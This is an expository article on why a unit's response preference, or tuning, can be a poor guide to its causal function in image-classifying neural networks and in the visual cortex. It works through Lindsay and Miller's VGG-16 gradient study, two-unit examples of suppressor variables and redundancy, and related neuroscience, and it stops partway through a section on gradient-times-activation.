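# Why a unit's response preference can mislead about its function in deep networks and visual cortex

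## What a unit responds to and what it does

A neuron's tuning is the way its response varies from one stimulus to another. A neuron in the visual cortex may fire rapidly for a vertical bar and hardly at all for a horizontal one, and physiologists then say it is tuned to vertical. Researchers describe the units of artificial neural networks in the same way, so a unit most active for photographs of toasters is called a toaster unit. Function, by contrast, is what the neuron or unit contributes to the animal's judgement or the network's output. To establish it, researchers have to change the unit or calculate what would happen if it changed. Tuning is sometimes a good guide to function and sometimes a poor one. Because tuning is much easier to measure, especially in brains, much of what people believe about the parts of visual systems depends on how closely the two agree.

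### How an image classifier works

Much of the evidence comes from convolutional neural networks, programs that learn to sort images into categories. *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance in a large-scale visual system model* (Lindsay and Miller, 2018) uses a typical one, VGG-16, as a stand-in for the visual system. VGG-16 takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer passes a set of filters over it. A filter is a small grid of weights, three by three in VGG-16. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results.

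Suppose that each row of a filter reads −1, 0, 1, and that brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Over a patch that is black on the left and white on the right, the sum is 3. Over an even grey it is 0. Over a patch that is white on the left and black on the right it is −3, which the network replaces with 0, as it does with every negative sum. This filter therefore responds best to one kind of vertical edge. (Real filters in the first layer have a separate grid of weights for each colour.)

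Applying one filter at every position gives a grid of responses, the feature map, which shows where in the image the pattern occurs. Each layer has many filters, and each filter produces its own map. The filters in the first layer work on pixels, and those in each later layer work on the maps from the layer before, so later filters come to respond to textures and parts of objects. At several points the network also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which makes the responses depend less on exactly where a pattern lies. By the last of the thirteen convolutional layers, the maps measure 14 by 14. Two further layers of 4,096 units each combine information from all positions in all of these maps, and a final layer of 1,000 units, one for each category, gives the answer. The stage that turns the activity of many units into a decision is called the readout.

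The network learns its filters by classifying labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how to change each weight to reduce the errors. All the elements of a feature map share one filter, so they respond to the same pattern in different places, and researchers often average over the map and treat it as one thing. The word "unit" can mean either a single artificial neuron or a whole feature map in a convolutional layer.

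### Where the idea of tuning comes from

Researchers described cells by their best stimulus long before these networks existed. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, at Johns Hopkins University, began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. They used the small spots of light and black dots that worked well on the retina, and made almost no progress for about a month. Then, as Hubel (1981) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, a cell fired in a burst while they were inserting a glass slide with a black dot on it. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of orientations.

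Their first full report was *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959). In *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962), they distinguished simple cells from complex cells. Simple cells respond to a bar or edge at one place, while complex cells respond to the right orientation anywhere within a small region. They proposed that a complex cell gets its input from many simple cells with the same preferred orientation and slightly different positions.

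Plotting a neuron's firing rate against the orientation of a bar gives a tuning curve, often bell-shaped with its peak at the preferred orientation. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare such a neuron to a radio tuned to one station. On the usual reading, set out in *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a flat curve means the neuron carries no information about the feature, and a peak means the neuron is selective for it. Both interpretations concern what the neuron encodes, not what the rest of the brain does with the signal.

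Hubel and Wiesel were interested in that further question from the start. In the introduction to their 1959 paper, which Wurtz (2009) quotes in *Recounting the impact of Hubel and Wiesel*, they hoped to learn from differences in responses "the part each stage plays in visual perception". That already meant inferring function from tuning, a natural step because an experimenter can show an animal any image and record a cell's response. Silencing a single neuron to see what difference it makes is far harder, and Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) still described it as technically difficult in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*.

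Researchers also describe units in artificial networks by what they respond to, partly because the networks' design derives from models of visual cortex. Lindsay's (2020) review, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, traces the design to the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima built in 1980 with one type of element named after simple cells and another after complex cells. In a modern network, the filters correspond to simple cells and the shrinking step to complex cells, so it was natural to study these networks with the physiologist's methods. Researchers look for the photographs that activate a unit most, or they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the unit is as active as possible. Barrett and colleagues describe the usual result: units prefer edges in the early layers, complex textures in the middle and recognizable objects at the end, although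 many units in the middle layers have no preferred image that anyone can name.

Response preferences also appealed to researchers because they are easy to put into words. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, observe that researchers often offer the selectivity of single units, meaning how unevenly each unit responds across categories, as an account of "what" a network is "doing". The habit persists in work on language models, where the common automated method describes an internal feature by the inputs that activate it most. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) criticizes that method for leaving out the feature's effect on the model's output.

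### Two measures of tuning

To compare tuning with anything else, researchers need a number for it. Lindsay and Miller used a tuning value, which they computed for every feature map and every category:

$$T_c = \frac{\bar{r}_c - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}_c$ is the unit's mean response to images of category *c*, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of its responses to images of all the categories. For example, a unit might have an overall mean response of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. If its mean response is 3.2 to toasters and 1.6 to bathtubs, its tuning value is (3.2 − 2.0) / 0.8 = 1.5 for toasters and −0.5 for bathtubs. Their study used twenty categories, so each unit has twenty tuning values, which together make up its tuning curve.

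The class selectivity index gives one number for the whole unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it from indices that neuroscientists had long used:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

$\mu_{max}$ is the unit's mean response to the class that it responds to most strongly, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its mean response to all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Suppose the unit above responds most strongly to toasters, and the twenty categories have equal numbers of images. Its mean response to the other nineteen is then about 1.94, and its index is (3.2 − 1.94) / (3.2 + 1.94), or about 0.25.

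The two measures can disagree about the same unit. Adding 2 to every response, as if the unit had a higher resting level, leaves its tuning value for toasters at 1.5 but lowers its index to about 0.14. The index also misses some kinds of information, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. For example, in a task with ten classes, a unit that gives a response of 1 to five classes and 0 to the other five has an index of only about 0.38, even though it divides the classes in half, which helps in sorting images.

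Both measures depend only on the images and the unit's responses to them. In a network like VGG-16, where signals run in one direction, deleting every layer after the unit would change neither number.

### Measuring what a unit does

A unit's function is its effect on what comes after it. Kriegeskorte and Wei regard the tuning curve as a useful description that misleads when people treat it as a mechanism. They also consider a downstream neuron, which receives signals from a whole population and has to extract what is relevant to a decision. Information can be present in the population without affecting that decision. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people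 categorize the object.

One way to measure a unit's influence is to calculate a gradient, the rate at which one quantity changes with another. If raising a unit's activity by 0.1 would raise the network's score for "toaster" by 0.02, the gradient of that score with respect to the unit's activity is 0.2. Backpropagation, which computes gradients for the weights during training, can also compute them for activity. In Lindsay and Miller's study, a unit's gradient value expresses how its activity would have to change to make the network more likely to report a given category, with a positive value meaning an increase and a negative value a decrease. The calculation needs the complete equations of the system, so nobody can yet do it for a brain. It also describes the effect of a small change in activity, which may differ from the effect of a large one.

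The more familiar way to test what a unit does is to remove it. In a network, researchers do this by ablation, which means fixing the unit's activity, usually at zero or at its mean, and measuring how much worse the network performs. Lesions and drugs that silence tissue do something similar in brains, mostly to many neurons at once. The opposite test is to increase the unit's activity and see whether the output changes. In animals and human patients, researchers do this by passing small currents through an electrode.

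Removing a unit tests whether it is necessary for an output, meaning the output fails without it, while driving the unit tests whether its activity is sufficient to produce the output. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) applied both tests to groups of units in an artificial network called Topo-Omni. The paper concluded that face-selective units were both necessary for recognizing faces and sufficient to make the network perceive one. It tested necessity by suppressing the 10% of units in the vision part of the network that were most selective for faces, and sufficiency by raising the activity of face-selective units regardless of the actual image.

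If two units carry the same signal, removing either one may do no harm. Neither is necessary, though each might be sufficient. Leavitt and Morcos warn that such redundancy can lead researchers to dismiss a property that the network depends on. Conversely, a first-layer filter for vertical edges could be necessary for recognizing toasters, but activating it would be unlikely to make the network classify an image as a toaster.

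An intervention also affects the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues describe a brain region in zebra finches where sudden silencing disrupts song at once, while permanent destruction causes a deficit from which the birds recover. The sudden silencing had upset downstream circuits, so an experimenter who had tried only that would have overestimated the region's role in song.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call the double dissociation the gold standard for showing that two abilities depend on separate machinery. In a double dissociation, removing one component impairs the first ability and spares the second, and removing another component does the reverse. In practice, they write, researchers rely on a proxy for this causal test. They measure selectivity, which is whether single neurons or small volumes of brain tissue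 respond more during one task than during another.

### The claim

In a review, Lindsay concluded that the role a unit in an image classifier plays in classifying an image as a certain category is "not tightly correlated with how strongly it responds to images ...". This conclusion is based on work by Lindsay and Miller, who compared tuning values with gradient values in VGG-16. Ablation studies have produced similar results. Morcos and colleagues, for example, found that a unit's class selectivity poorly predicted how much damage its removal does. Lindsay wrote that these findings should "give neuroscientists pause" about how much a tuning-based analysis can reveal of the brain.

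In Lindsay and Miller's data, the correlation between units' tuning values and gradient values was higher than chance in every layer, and its average rose from about 0.2 in the early layers to about 0.5 in the late ones. At a correlation of 0.5, a straight-line prediction from a unit's tuning values would account for about a quarter of the variation in its gradient values. At 0.2, it would account for only 4%. Tuning of this kind therefore supports a guess about function, and a better guess near the output than near the input, but the guess could easily be wrong for any single unit.

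The warning to neuroscientists also depends on the network resembling the brain in the relevant respect. Lindsay takes the resemblance seriously because the activity of units in these networks predicts the responses of neurons in the visual cortex better than any earlier method did, with later layers matching later visual areas. But a standard classifier has no feedback connections and is trained in a way that many consider biologically implausible. The network does show that a system can recognize objects well while its units' tuning and function correspond only loosely, so good vision alone is not evidence that they correspond closely in the cortex. Finding out whether they do requires experiments on brains, and Lindsay and Miller found that the existing results were mixed. Electrical stimulation of groups of neurons had tended to shift perception in line with the neurons' tuning, but some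 studies that related single neurons to an animal's decisions had found that a neuron's preferred stimulus did not always indicate its causal role.

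## Why preference and influence can differ: the mathematics

A unit's tuning can differ from its function even in a system of two units, with a readout that subtracts one unit's response from the other's.

### Two units and a subtraction

Suppose that a network has to tell toasters from bathtubs, and that half of its photographs show each. Let *s* be the category signal, +1 for a toaster and −1 for a bathtub. The photographs also vary in something irrelevant, such as the lighting, and *d* is the value of that nuisance. It follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for both categories, so it is often larger than the signal. Two units respond to a mixture of signal and nuisance:

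$$u_1 = s + d, \qquad u_2 = 0.5s + d$$

The readout doubles the difference between them:

$$y = 2u_1 - 2u_2 = 2(s + d) - 2(0.5s + d) = s$$

The nuisance cancels, so the sign of *y* always gives the right category. For a bathtub with *d* = 3, unit 1 responds with 2, unit 2 responds with 2.5, and the output is −1.

Both units prefer toasters. Unit 1 has a mean response of 1 to toasters and −1 to bathtubs, and unit 2 has means of 0.5 and −0.5. Dividing the toaster means by the units' standard deviations, about 2.24 and 2.06, gives tuning values for toasters of 0.45 and 0.24. Guessing "toaster" whenever unit 2's response is positive would be right about 60% of the time. A physiologist would call unit 2 a toaster unit, but the readout gives it a weight of −2, so raising its activity always lowers the score for "toaster". An increase of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2.

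The readout still depends on unit 2. Setting unit 2 to zero leaves an output of 2(*s* + *d*), which has the wrong sign whenever the nuisance opposes the signal and is larger than 1 in magnitude. The nuisance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, so this happens about 31% of the time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 69%. The bathtub above now gets a score of +4 and is classified as a toaster. Setting unit 1 to zero instead leaves an output of −*s* − 2*d*, which is right only 40% of the time. This is worse than guessing because the weight on unit 2 has the wrong sign when that unit is used alone.

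(These responses can be negative, whereas those in VGG-16 cannot. Adding a resting level of 10 to both units would make almost all of them positive, and the subtraction would remove it again. To get the same accuracies, an experimenter would then have to fix the ablated unit at its mean of 10.)

The formulas show where the disagreement comes from. With two equally common categories coded as +1 and −1, a unit's tuning value for toasters is

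$$T_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u_i, s)}{\sigma_i}$$

where the covariance measures how far the unit's response and the category rise and fall together, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the unit's responses. The unit's influence on the output is the gradient $\partial y / \partial u_i$, which for a linear readout is simply the weight $w_i$. The weight does not appear in the formula for tuning. What the readout depends on here is the difference between the units, a direction in the network's activity that belongs to neither of them.

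### Untuned but needed, tuned but idle

Now let unit 2 carry only the nuisance, so its response is *d*. The readout can recover the signal as unit 1 minus unit 2. Unit 2 has the same mean response to toasters and bathtubs, so its tuning value is 0. Setting its response to zero still cuts accuracy to 69%, as before.

Statisticians have known of such variables since at least the 1970s and call them suppressors, according to *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021). In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model predicts the disease better if it also uses the patient's age.

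A variable unrelated to the category can help to identify it, because the two become related once another variable is known. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) expresses this in terms of conditional probabilities. For example, if unit 1 responds with 2, the photograph shows either a toaster with *d* = 1 or a bathtub with *d* = 3, and unit 2's response shows which one it is.

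Conversely, a well-tuned unit can have no influence on the output. Suppose we add a third unit that is an exact copy of unit 1, but the readout gives it a weight of 0. This unit is as well tuned as any in the network, yet removing it does not change the output.

| Unit | Response | Tuning value for toasters | Weight | Accuracy with the unit at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | *s* + *d* | 0.45 | 2 | 40% |
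| Unit 2 | 0.5*s* + *d* | 0.24 | −2 | 69% |
| Unit 2, nuisance only | *d* | 0 | −1 | 69% |
| Unused copy of unit 1 | *s* + *d* | 0.45 | 0 | 100% |

### Untuned neurons in brains

Physiologists have often left untuned neurons out of their analyses. Joel Zylberberg argued against this in *Untuned but not irrelevant* (2017). A neuron's response to the same stimulus varies from trial to trial, and neurons often share part of this variation, which neuroscientists call noise correlation. If an untuned neuron shares noise with tuned ones, a readout can use it to remove some of their noise, as with the unit that carries only *d*. The whole population then holds more information about the stimulus than the tuned neurons alone.

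Daume, Kamiński and colleagues (2024), in *Control of working memory by phase–amplitude coupling of human hippocampal neurons*, found an effect of this kind in people. They recorded from 36 patients who had electrodes in their brains to monitor their epilepsy, while the patients kept pictures from five categories in mind. Some neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, fired differently for different categories. A linear decoder identified the category 73% of the time from these neurons' activity while the patients looked at the pictures. Other neurons followed the interplay of slow and fast brain rhythms. The decoder identified the category only 26% of the time from the neurons in this second group that were not also category neurons, which did not differ significantly from the 20% expected by chance.

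Adding a rhythm-following neuron to the set nevertheless improved decoding of the category a patient was remembering. To find out why, Daume and colleagues shuffled the trials within each condition separately for each neuron, which preserved each neuron's own responses but destroyed the noise correlations. After the shuffle, the rhythm-following neurons no longer helped. The same shuffle would ruin the subtraction in the two-unit example. If unit 2 carried the nuisance from a different photograph, subtracting it would add a second error instead of cancelling the first, and accuracy would be 64%, lower than without unit 2.

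The decoder was the researchers' tool, however, so its success does not show that the patients' brains used the information. One hint that they did is that, on trials with correct answers, the noise correlations between the two groups were stronger when patients answered quickly than when they answered slowly.

A neuron can also look untuned because the experimenter measured the wrong feature of its activity. *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons* describes cells in the auditory and frontal cortex of rats whose average firing rates had no obvious relation to the task. The timing of their spikes still carried information about the sounds and the animals' decisions. These cells have a preference that their average firing rates don't show, so they can be informative without cancelling another neuron's noise.

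### From weights to activation patterns

Neuroimaging researchers encountered the gap between tuning and weight when they inferred tuning from weights. They record brain activity through many channels, such as electrodes on the scalp, and train a linear classifier to tell which of two conditions a person was in. It was common to read the classifier's weights as a map of where the relevant brain activity lay. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed why this goes wrong. In one of their examples, a channel has the same mean in both conditions, yet the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the only informative channel. The informative channel alone correlates at 0.83 with the condition, and the weighted combination correlates at 0.92.

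Their remedy is to convert the weights into an activation pattern, which gives the strength and sign with which the extracted signal appears in each channel. Suppose that each unit's response, measured from its mean, is some multiple $a_i$ of the output *y* plus a remainder uncorrelated with *y*. The covariance of the unit with the output is then $a_i$ times the output's variance. But the output is itself a weighted sum of the units, so the same covariances can be computed from the weights. Equating the two gives

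$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\Sigma \mathbf{w}}{\mathrm{Var}(y)}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights and $\Sigma$ is the table of the units' variances and covariances. In the original two-unit example, the variances are 5 and 4.25, the covariance is 4.5 and the output's variance is 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4.5 \\ 4.5 & 4.25 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 - 9 \\ 9 - 8.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

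The weights (2, −2) become the pattern (1, 0.5), which is how much of *s* each unit contains. The unit that carries only *d* has a pattern value of 0 despite its weight of −1, and the unused copy has a pattern value of 1 despite its weight of 0.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated recordings from 64 channels, where they knew the true pattern. Only 10% of the data was signal, and 60% came from a distractor that partly overlapped the signal. The converted patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99. The raw weights of three classifiers correlated with it at 0.44 to 0.76, and all three had large weights in a corner of the grid that contained no signal. Researchers still use the conversion. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings before comparing brain regions.

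Haufe and colleagues' advice to look at patterns can fail in artificial networks. They motivate it with a surgeon who needs to know where to cut without damaging a brain function. But in the two-unit example, the unit carrying only *d* has a pattern value of 0, and removing it lowers performance by 31 percentage points. The advice suits neuroimaging because the classifier is the researcher's own tool and the brain may combine the same signals differently, so the classifier's weights don't show what the brain needs. In an artificial network, the weights are part of the system under study and give the influence directly. Haufe and colleagues note that the roles of patterns and weights reverse when an experimenter controls the brain activity, for instance by switching neurons with light, and measures the effect on behaviour.

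### When tuning and weight agree

The formula also shows that a unit's weight and pattern value must have the same sign if no unit is correlated with any other. Each pattern value is then the unit's weight multiplied by its own variance and divided by the output's variance, so if all the units also have equal variance, the pattern values are proportional to the weights. Haufe and colleagues remark that real neuroimaging data are hardly ever uncorrelated in this way.

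An activation pattern describes how units vary with the readout's output, while tuning describes how they vary with the category. Haufe and colleagues prove that the two are equivalent for the least-squares linear readout. They can differ for a poor readout, which may give a well-tuned unit no weight. If the units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a unit's tuning value is proportional to its weight in the least-squares readout.

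How quickly the agreement breaks down depends on the correlation. Let two units contain amounts $a_1$ and $a_2$ of the signal, and let their nuisances have equal variance and a correlation of $\rho$. The best weights are then proportional to

$$w_1 \propto a_1 - \rho a_2, \qquad w_2 \propto a_2 - \rho a_1$$

Take $a_1$ = 1 and $a_2$ = 0.5, as in the example. With no correlation, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.5, the same as the tuning. At a correlation of 0.5, the best readout gives exactly zero weight to unit 2, even though it prefers toasters. At 0.8, the ratio is 0.6 to −0.3, and at 1 the weights become equal and opposite. The less well-tuned unit's weight changes sign once the correlation exceeds the ratio of its signal to the other unit's. An untuned unit therefore gets a nonzero weight whenever there is any correlation.

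Preference and influence can differ when units' responses are correlated across images of the same category. Two units that prefer toasters always correlate to some extent across a mix of toasters and bathtubs, because both respond more to toasters, but that part of the correlation does not make preference and influence differ.

### Redundancy

Even when tuning and weight agree perfectly, removing a unit can suggest that it does nothing. Suppose that sixteen units each respond with *s* plus a nuisance that has a standard deviation of 2 and is uncorrelated across units. The best readout weights them all equally. One unit alone would identify the category correctly 69% of the time, and all sixteen together reach 97.7%. Removing one lowers this to 97.4%, and removing eight still leaves 92%. An experimenter who removed the units one at a time would see almost no effect each time, even though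 removing all sixteen would reduce the network to guessing.

Training can encourage such redundancy. Dropout, a common training method, silences a random fraction of the units at each step. Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network that memorizes its training labels could cope by storing the same information in several directions, with just enough copies to withstand the fraction silenced. They trained small networks on images of handwritten digits, with dropout fractions of 10%, 20% and 30%, and gave some of the networks random labels that they could only memorize. Removing units up to the fraction used in training reduced training accuracy only slightly in all the networks. Beyond that fraction, accuracy fell much faster in the networks with random labels.

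Whether duplication protects a network, however, depends on how the readout combines the copies. In the two-unit example, the readout could split unit 1's weight of 2 equally between unit 1 and its copy. The output would still equal *s*, but removing the copy would leave *s* + *d* − 2(0.5*s* + *d*), which is −*d*. The output would no longer depend on *s*, and accuracy would fall to 50%.

To detect redundancy, researchers have to remove units together. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines the interaction between two neurons as the effect of changing both, minus the effects of changing each alone. If two units both carry a noiseless *s* and the readout adds them, removing either one does not change performance, but removing both lowers it by 50 percentage points, so the interaction is 50. The paper's method tests all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons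 to find minimal sets, which have a large effect although no smaller set within them does. The method chooses six of the twelve using a calculated estimate of their effect, so that it does not exclude neurons merely for having a weak effect alone.

Individual connections can be just as dispensable. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) found that setting a single weight to zero in a large image classifier changed accuracy by hardly more than noise, but that low-weight connections mattered collectively.

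### Influence through several layers

Most units in a deep network reach the output only through later layers, so no single weight gives their influence. The chain rule of calculus does. It multiplies the derivatives along each path from the unit to the output and adds up the paths:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial u} = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial v_j} \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial u}$$

Here $v_j$ are the units of the next layer. If there are more layers, each adds another factor to the products.

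For example, a unit that prefers toasters might feed two units in the next layer, with weights of 2 and 3. Increasing the first one's activity by 1 raises the score for "toaster" by 0.5, and the same increase in the second lowers it by 0.4. The original unit's influence on the score is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−0.4) = −0.2. Its activity therefore makes the network less likely to report a toaster, even though it excites a unit that raises the toaster score.

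This influence also changes from image to image. VGG-16 replaces negative sums with zero, so a small change does not pass through a unit whose sum is well below zero. If an image puts the second of those later units in that state, its path contributes nothing, and the original unit's influence becomes +1. Lindsay and Miller therefore averaged each gradient value over many images. They relied on the signs and relative sizes of these values, because repeated multiplication can make them very small in the earliest layers.

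Raising the activity of units that prefer a category in one layer need not raise the activity of units that prefer it in the next, because a unit's effect depends on the weights that follow it. The readout in the two-unit example could be a second-layer unit with a perfect preference for toasters. Raising both first-layer units by the same amount would leave it unchanged, since it responds only to their difference. Raising them in proportion to their tuning values would have only 28% of the effect that a change of the same overall size could have by raising unit 1 and lowering unit 2. Lindsay and Miller saw the same kind of mismatch in VGG-16, where extra activity in units tuned to a stimulus at one layer did not necessarily activate the units tuned to it at the next.

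## Gradients compared with tuning in an image classifier

Lindsay and Miller used backpropagation to compute the influence of all 4,224 feature maps in the thirteen convolutional layers of VGG-16 and compared it with the maps' tuning.

The experiment started with a copy of the network already trained to classify ImageNet. It used twenty of ImageNet's thousand categories, including toasters, bathtubs, artichokes and garden spiders, with 35 photographs per category from outside the training set. A map's response to a photograph was its average activity over all positions, and its responses to the 700 photographs gave its twenty tuning values, one for each category.

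### The gradient value

To calculate the gradient values, Lindsay and Miller combined pairs of the photographs from different categories by halving their pixel values and adding them together, so that a toaster might appear transparently over a bathtub. The network's original classifier gives each of the thousand categories a probability. The error for "toaster" is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of that category's probability. It is 1.61 when the probability is 0.2, 0.11 when it is 0.9, and 0 when it is 1.

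Lindsay and Miller (2017), in *Understanding Biological Visual Attention Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, a preprint of the same study, write out the gradient value of feature map *k* for category *c*:

$$g_c^{k} = -\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n=1}^{N_c}\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial E_c(n)}{\partial x_{ij}^{k}(n)}$$

Here $x_{ij}^{k}(n)$ is the map's activity at position (*i*, *j*) for overlaid image *n*, and $E_c(n)$ is the error for category *c*. The inner sum averages over the map's *H* × *W* positions, and the outer sum over the $N_c$ = 35 images. If more activity would reduce the error, the derivative is negative, and the minus sign in front makes the gradient value positive.

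Changing a map's activity can alter the scores of all the categories, which compete because their probabilities must add up to 1. For a single position, the gradient works out as

$$-\frac{\partial E_c}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}$$

where $z_j$ is the score for category *j* and $p_j$ is its probability. Suppose that the network gives an overlaid image a probability of 0.2 for "toaster" and 0.8 for "bathtub", and that extra activity raises the toaster score at a rate of 0.3 and the bathtub score at a rate of 0.5. The gradient for toasters is then 0.3 − (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5) = −0.16. It is negative even though the activity raises the toaster score, because it raises the bathtub score more. This makes the comparison with tuning a fair one, since a tuning value also measures one category against the others.

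### How closely the two agreed

Each map now had twenty tuning values and twenty gradient values. Lindsay and Miller correlated the two lists for each map and averaged the results within each layer, which gave the rise from about 0.2 to about 0.5 described earlier. To find the correlation expected by chance, they paired each map's tuning values with the gradient values of another map chosen at random. This shuffle preserves any pattern that all the maps share, such as one category having large gradients in every map, so such a pattern can't explain why the true pairs had higher correlations.

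Correlations varied considerably between individual maps. The three examples that Lindsay and Miller show had correlations of 0.635 (layer 6), 0.253 (layer 11) and 0.412 (layer 13). With only twenty categories, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 to differ significantly from zero by the usual standard, so the last two are weak evidence on their own. The averages are much more reliable because they combine up to 512 maps per layer.

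A correlation also ignores the average of each list. Suppose a map has tuning values of −1, 0 and 1 for three categories and gradient values of −3, −2 and −1. The correlation is a perfect 1, yet raising the map's activity would make the network less likely to report any of the three. Lindsay and Miller therefore looked at the gradient values in the last four convolutional layers for cases where a map's tuning value was above 1, a strong preference given that the average size of a tuning value was 0.38. Some of these gradient values were close to zero and others were negative. So even near the classifier, some maps that strongly preferred a category contributed little to reporting it or made the network less likely to report it.

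In their 2017 preprint, Lindsay and Miller wrote that the correlation suggests a map's response is "indicative of its functional role", though imperfectly. In the published 2018 paper, they called the same correlation relatively low. Both descriptions are fair for the late layers, but the second fits a correlation of 0.2 better.

### The same tuning in two tasks

Lindsay and Miller repeated the comparison with gratings (patterns of parallel stripes) at nine orientations. They replaced the network's final layer with nine small classifiers, each of which detected one orientation. They measured tuning with gratings that filled the image, and calculated gradients from images containing two smaller gratings that differed in orientation and colour.

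The correlations for orientation were lower than for objects, and in the early layers they were negative on average. This is awkward for the tradition that began with Hubel and Wiesel, because physiologists usually describe the first stage of visual cortex by its orientation tuning, and the early layers of VGG-16 best predict activity there. The correlation again rose with depth, although orientation tuning was strongest in the middle layers, so stronger tuning did not by itself make tuning a better guide to function.

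Lindsay and Miller then changed the task but kept the two-grating images. The network now had to name the colour of the grating with a given orientation, using a new final layer that chose among five colours. A map's gradient value for vertical, for example, was the change in its activity that would help the network name the colour of the vertical grating. These gradient values correlated most highly with orientation tuning in the lower layers, the opposite of the trend in the detection task. This reversal also counts against the idea that the method of calculation itself produces higher correlations in later layers.

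A map's orientation tuning is the same in both tasks, because nothing before the final layer has changed. Its gradient values are not. Between the two tasks they were uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated, so no tuning curve could have matched both sets well. If two lists are uncorrelated with each other, the squares of a third list's correlations with them can add up to at most 1. A map whose tuning had a correlation of 0.8 with its gradient values in one task could reach no more than 0.6 in the other. A unit's function therefore has to be stated for a particular task. (Lindsay and Miller's main interest was attention, and they went on to adjust the maps' activity by each measure to see which improved performance more.)

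### What could have lowered the correlation

Some of the disagreement must come from measurement error. An average over 35 photographs has a standard error of about 0.17 standard deviations, nearly half of a typical tuning value of 0.38. When Lindsay and Miller shuffled the responses across categories and maps, the largest of a map's twenty tuning values still averaged 0.37. But errors of this size would account for at most a fifth of the variation among typical tuning values, and would reduce a true correlation of 1 only to about 0.9. The gradient values also contain errors, but sampling error in the tuning values cannot explain a correlation as low as 0.5, let alone 0.2.

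Averaging over positions may matter more. The gradient value measures the effect of raising a map by the same amount at every position. If activity over the toaster makes "toaster" more likely and activity over the background makes it less likely, the two effects cancel and the map appears to have no effect. The average covers 50,176 positions in the first layer and 196 in the last. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) separated the positive and negative effects within each map of ResNet-50, a later image classifier. In the early layers, maps with large positive effects also tended to have large negative ones, and this relationship weakened with depth. If VGG-16 behaves the same way, cancellation is worst in the layers where Lindsay and Miller found the lowest correlations. Nobody seems to have worked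 out how much of the rise from 0.2 to 0.5 cancellation explains.

The two measures also came from different images. Overlaying two photographs changes the activity throughout the network, including which sums fall below zero and so block the gradient. However, Lindsay and Miller had good reason not to use ordinary photographs, since gradients vanish on images that the network already classifies correctly. In the example above, the gradient was −0.16 when the network gave "toaster" a probability of 0.2. If the probability were 0.99, with the other 0.01 for "bathtub", the same effects on the scores would give a gradient of −0.002, eighty times smaller. Gradient values therefore mostly describe the images that the network gets wrong. Even if the network depended on a map for every easy photograph of a toaster, the map's gradient on those photographs would be close to zero.

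Because a gradient describes only the effect of a small change, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using large gradient-based scores as a shortlist to check by ablation or similar tests. For learned features in language models, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) found in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that gradients gave the correct sign of an ablation's effect in 91–97% of the cases where there was any effect. The gradient values from VGG-16 were reported without such a check.

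### Gradient times activation and integrated gradients

Often the question is how much a unit contributed to a particular output. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the unit's activity:

$$C_j = (h_j - h'_j)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}$$

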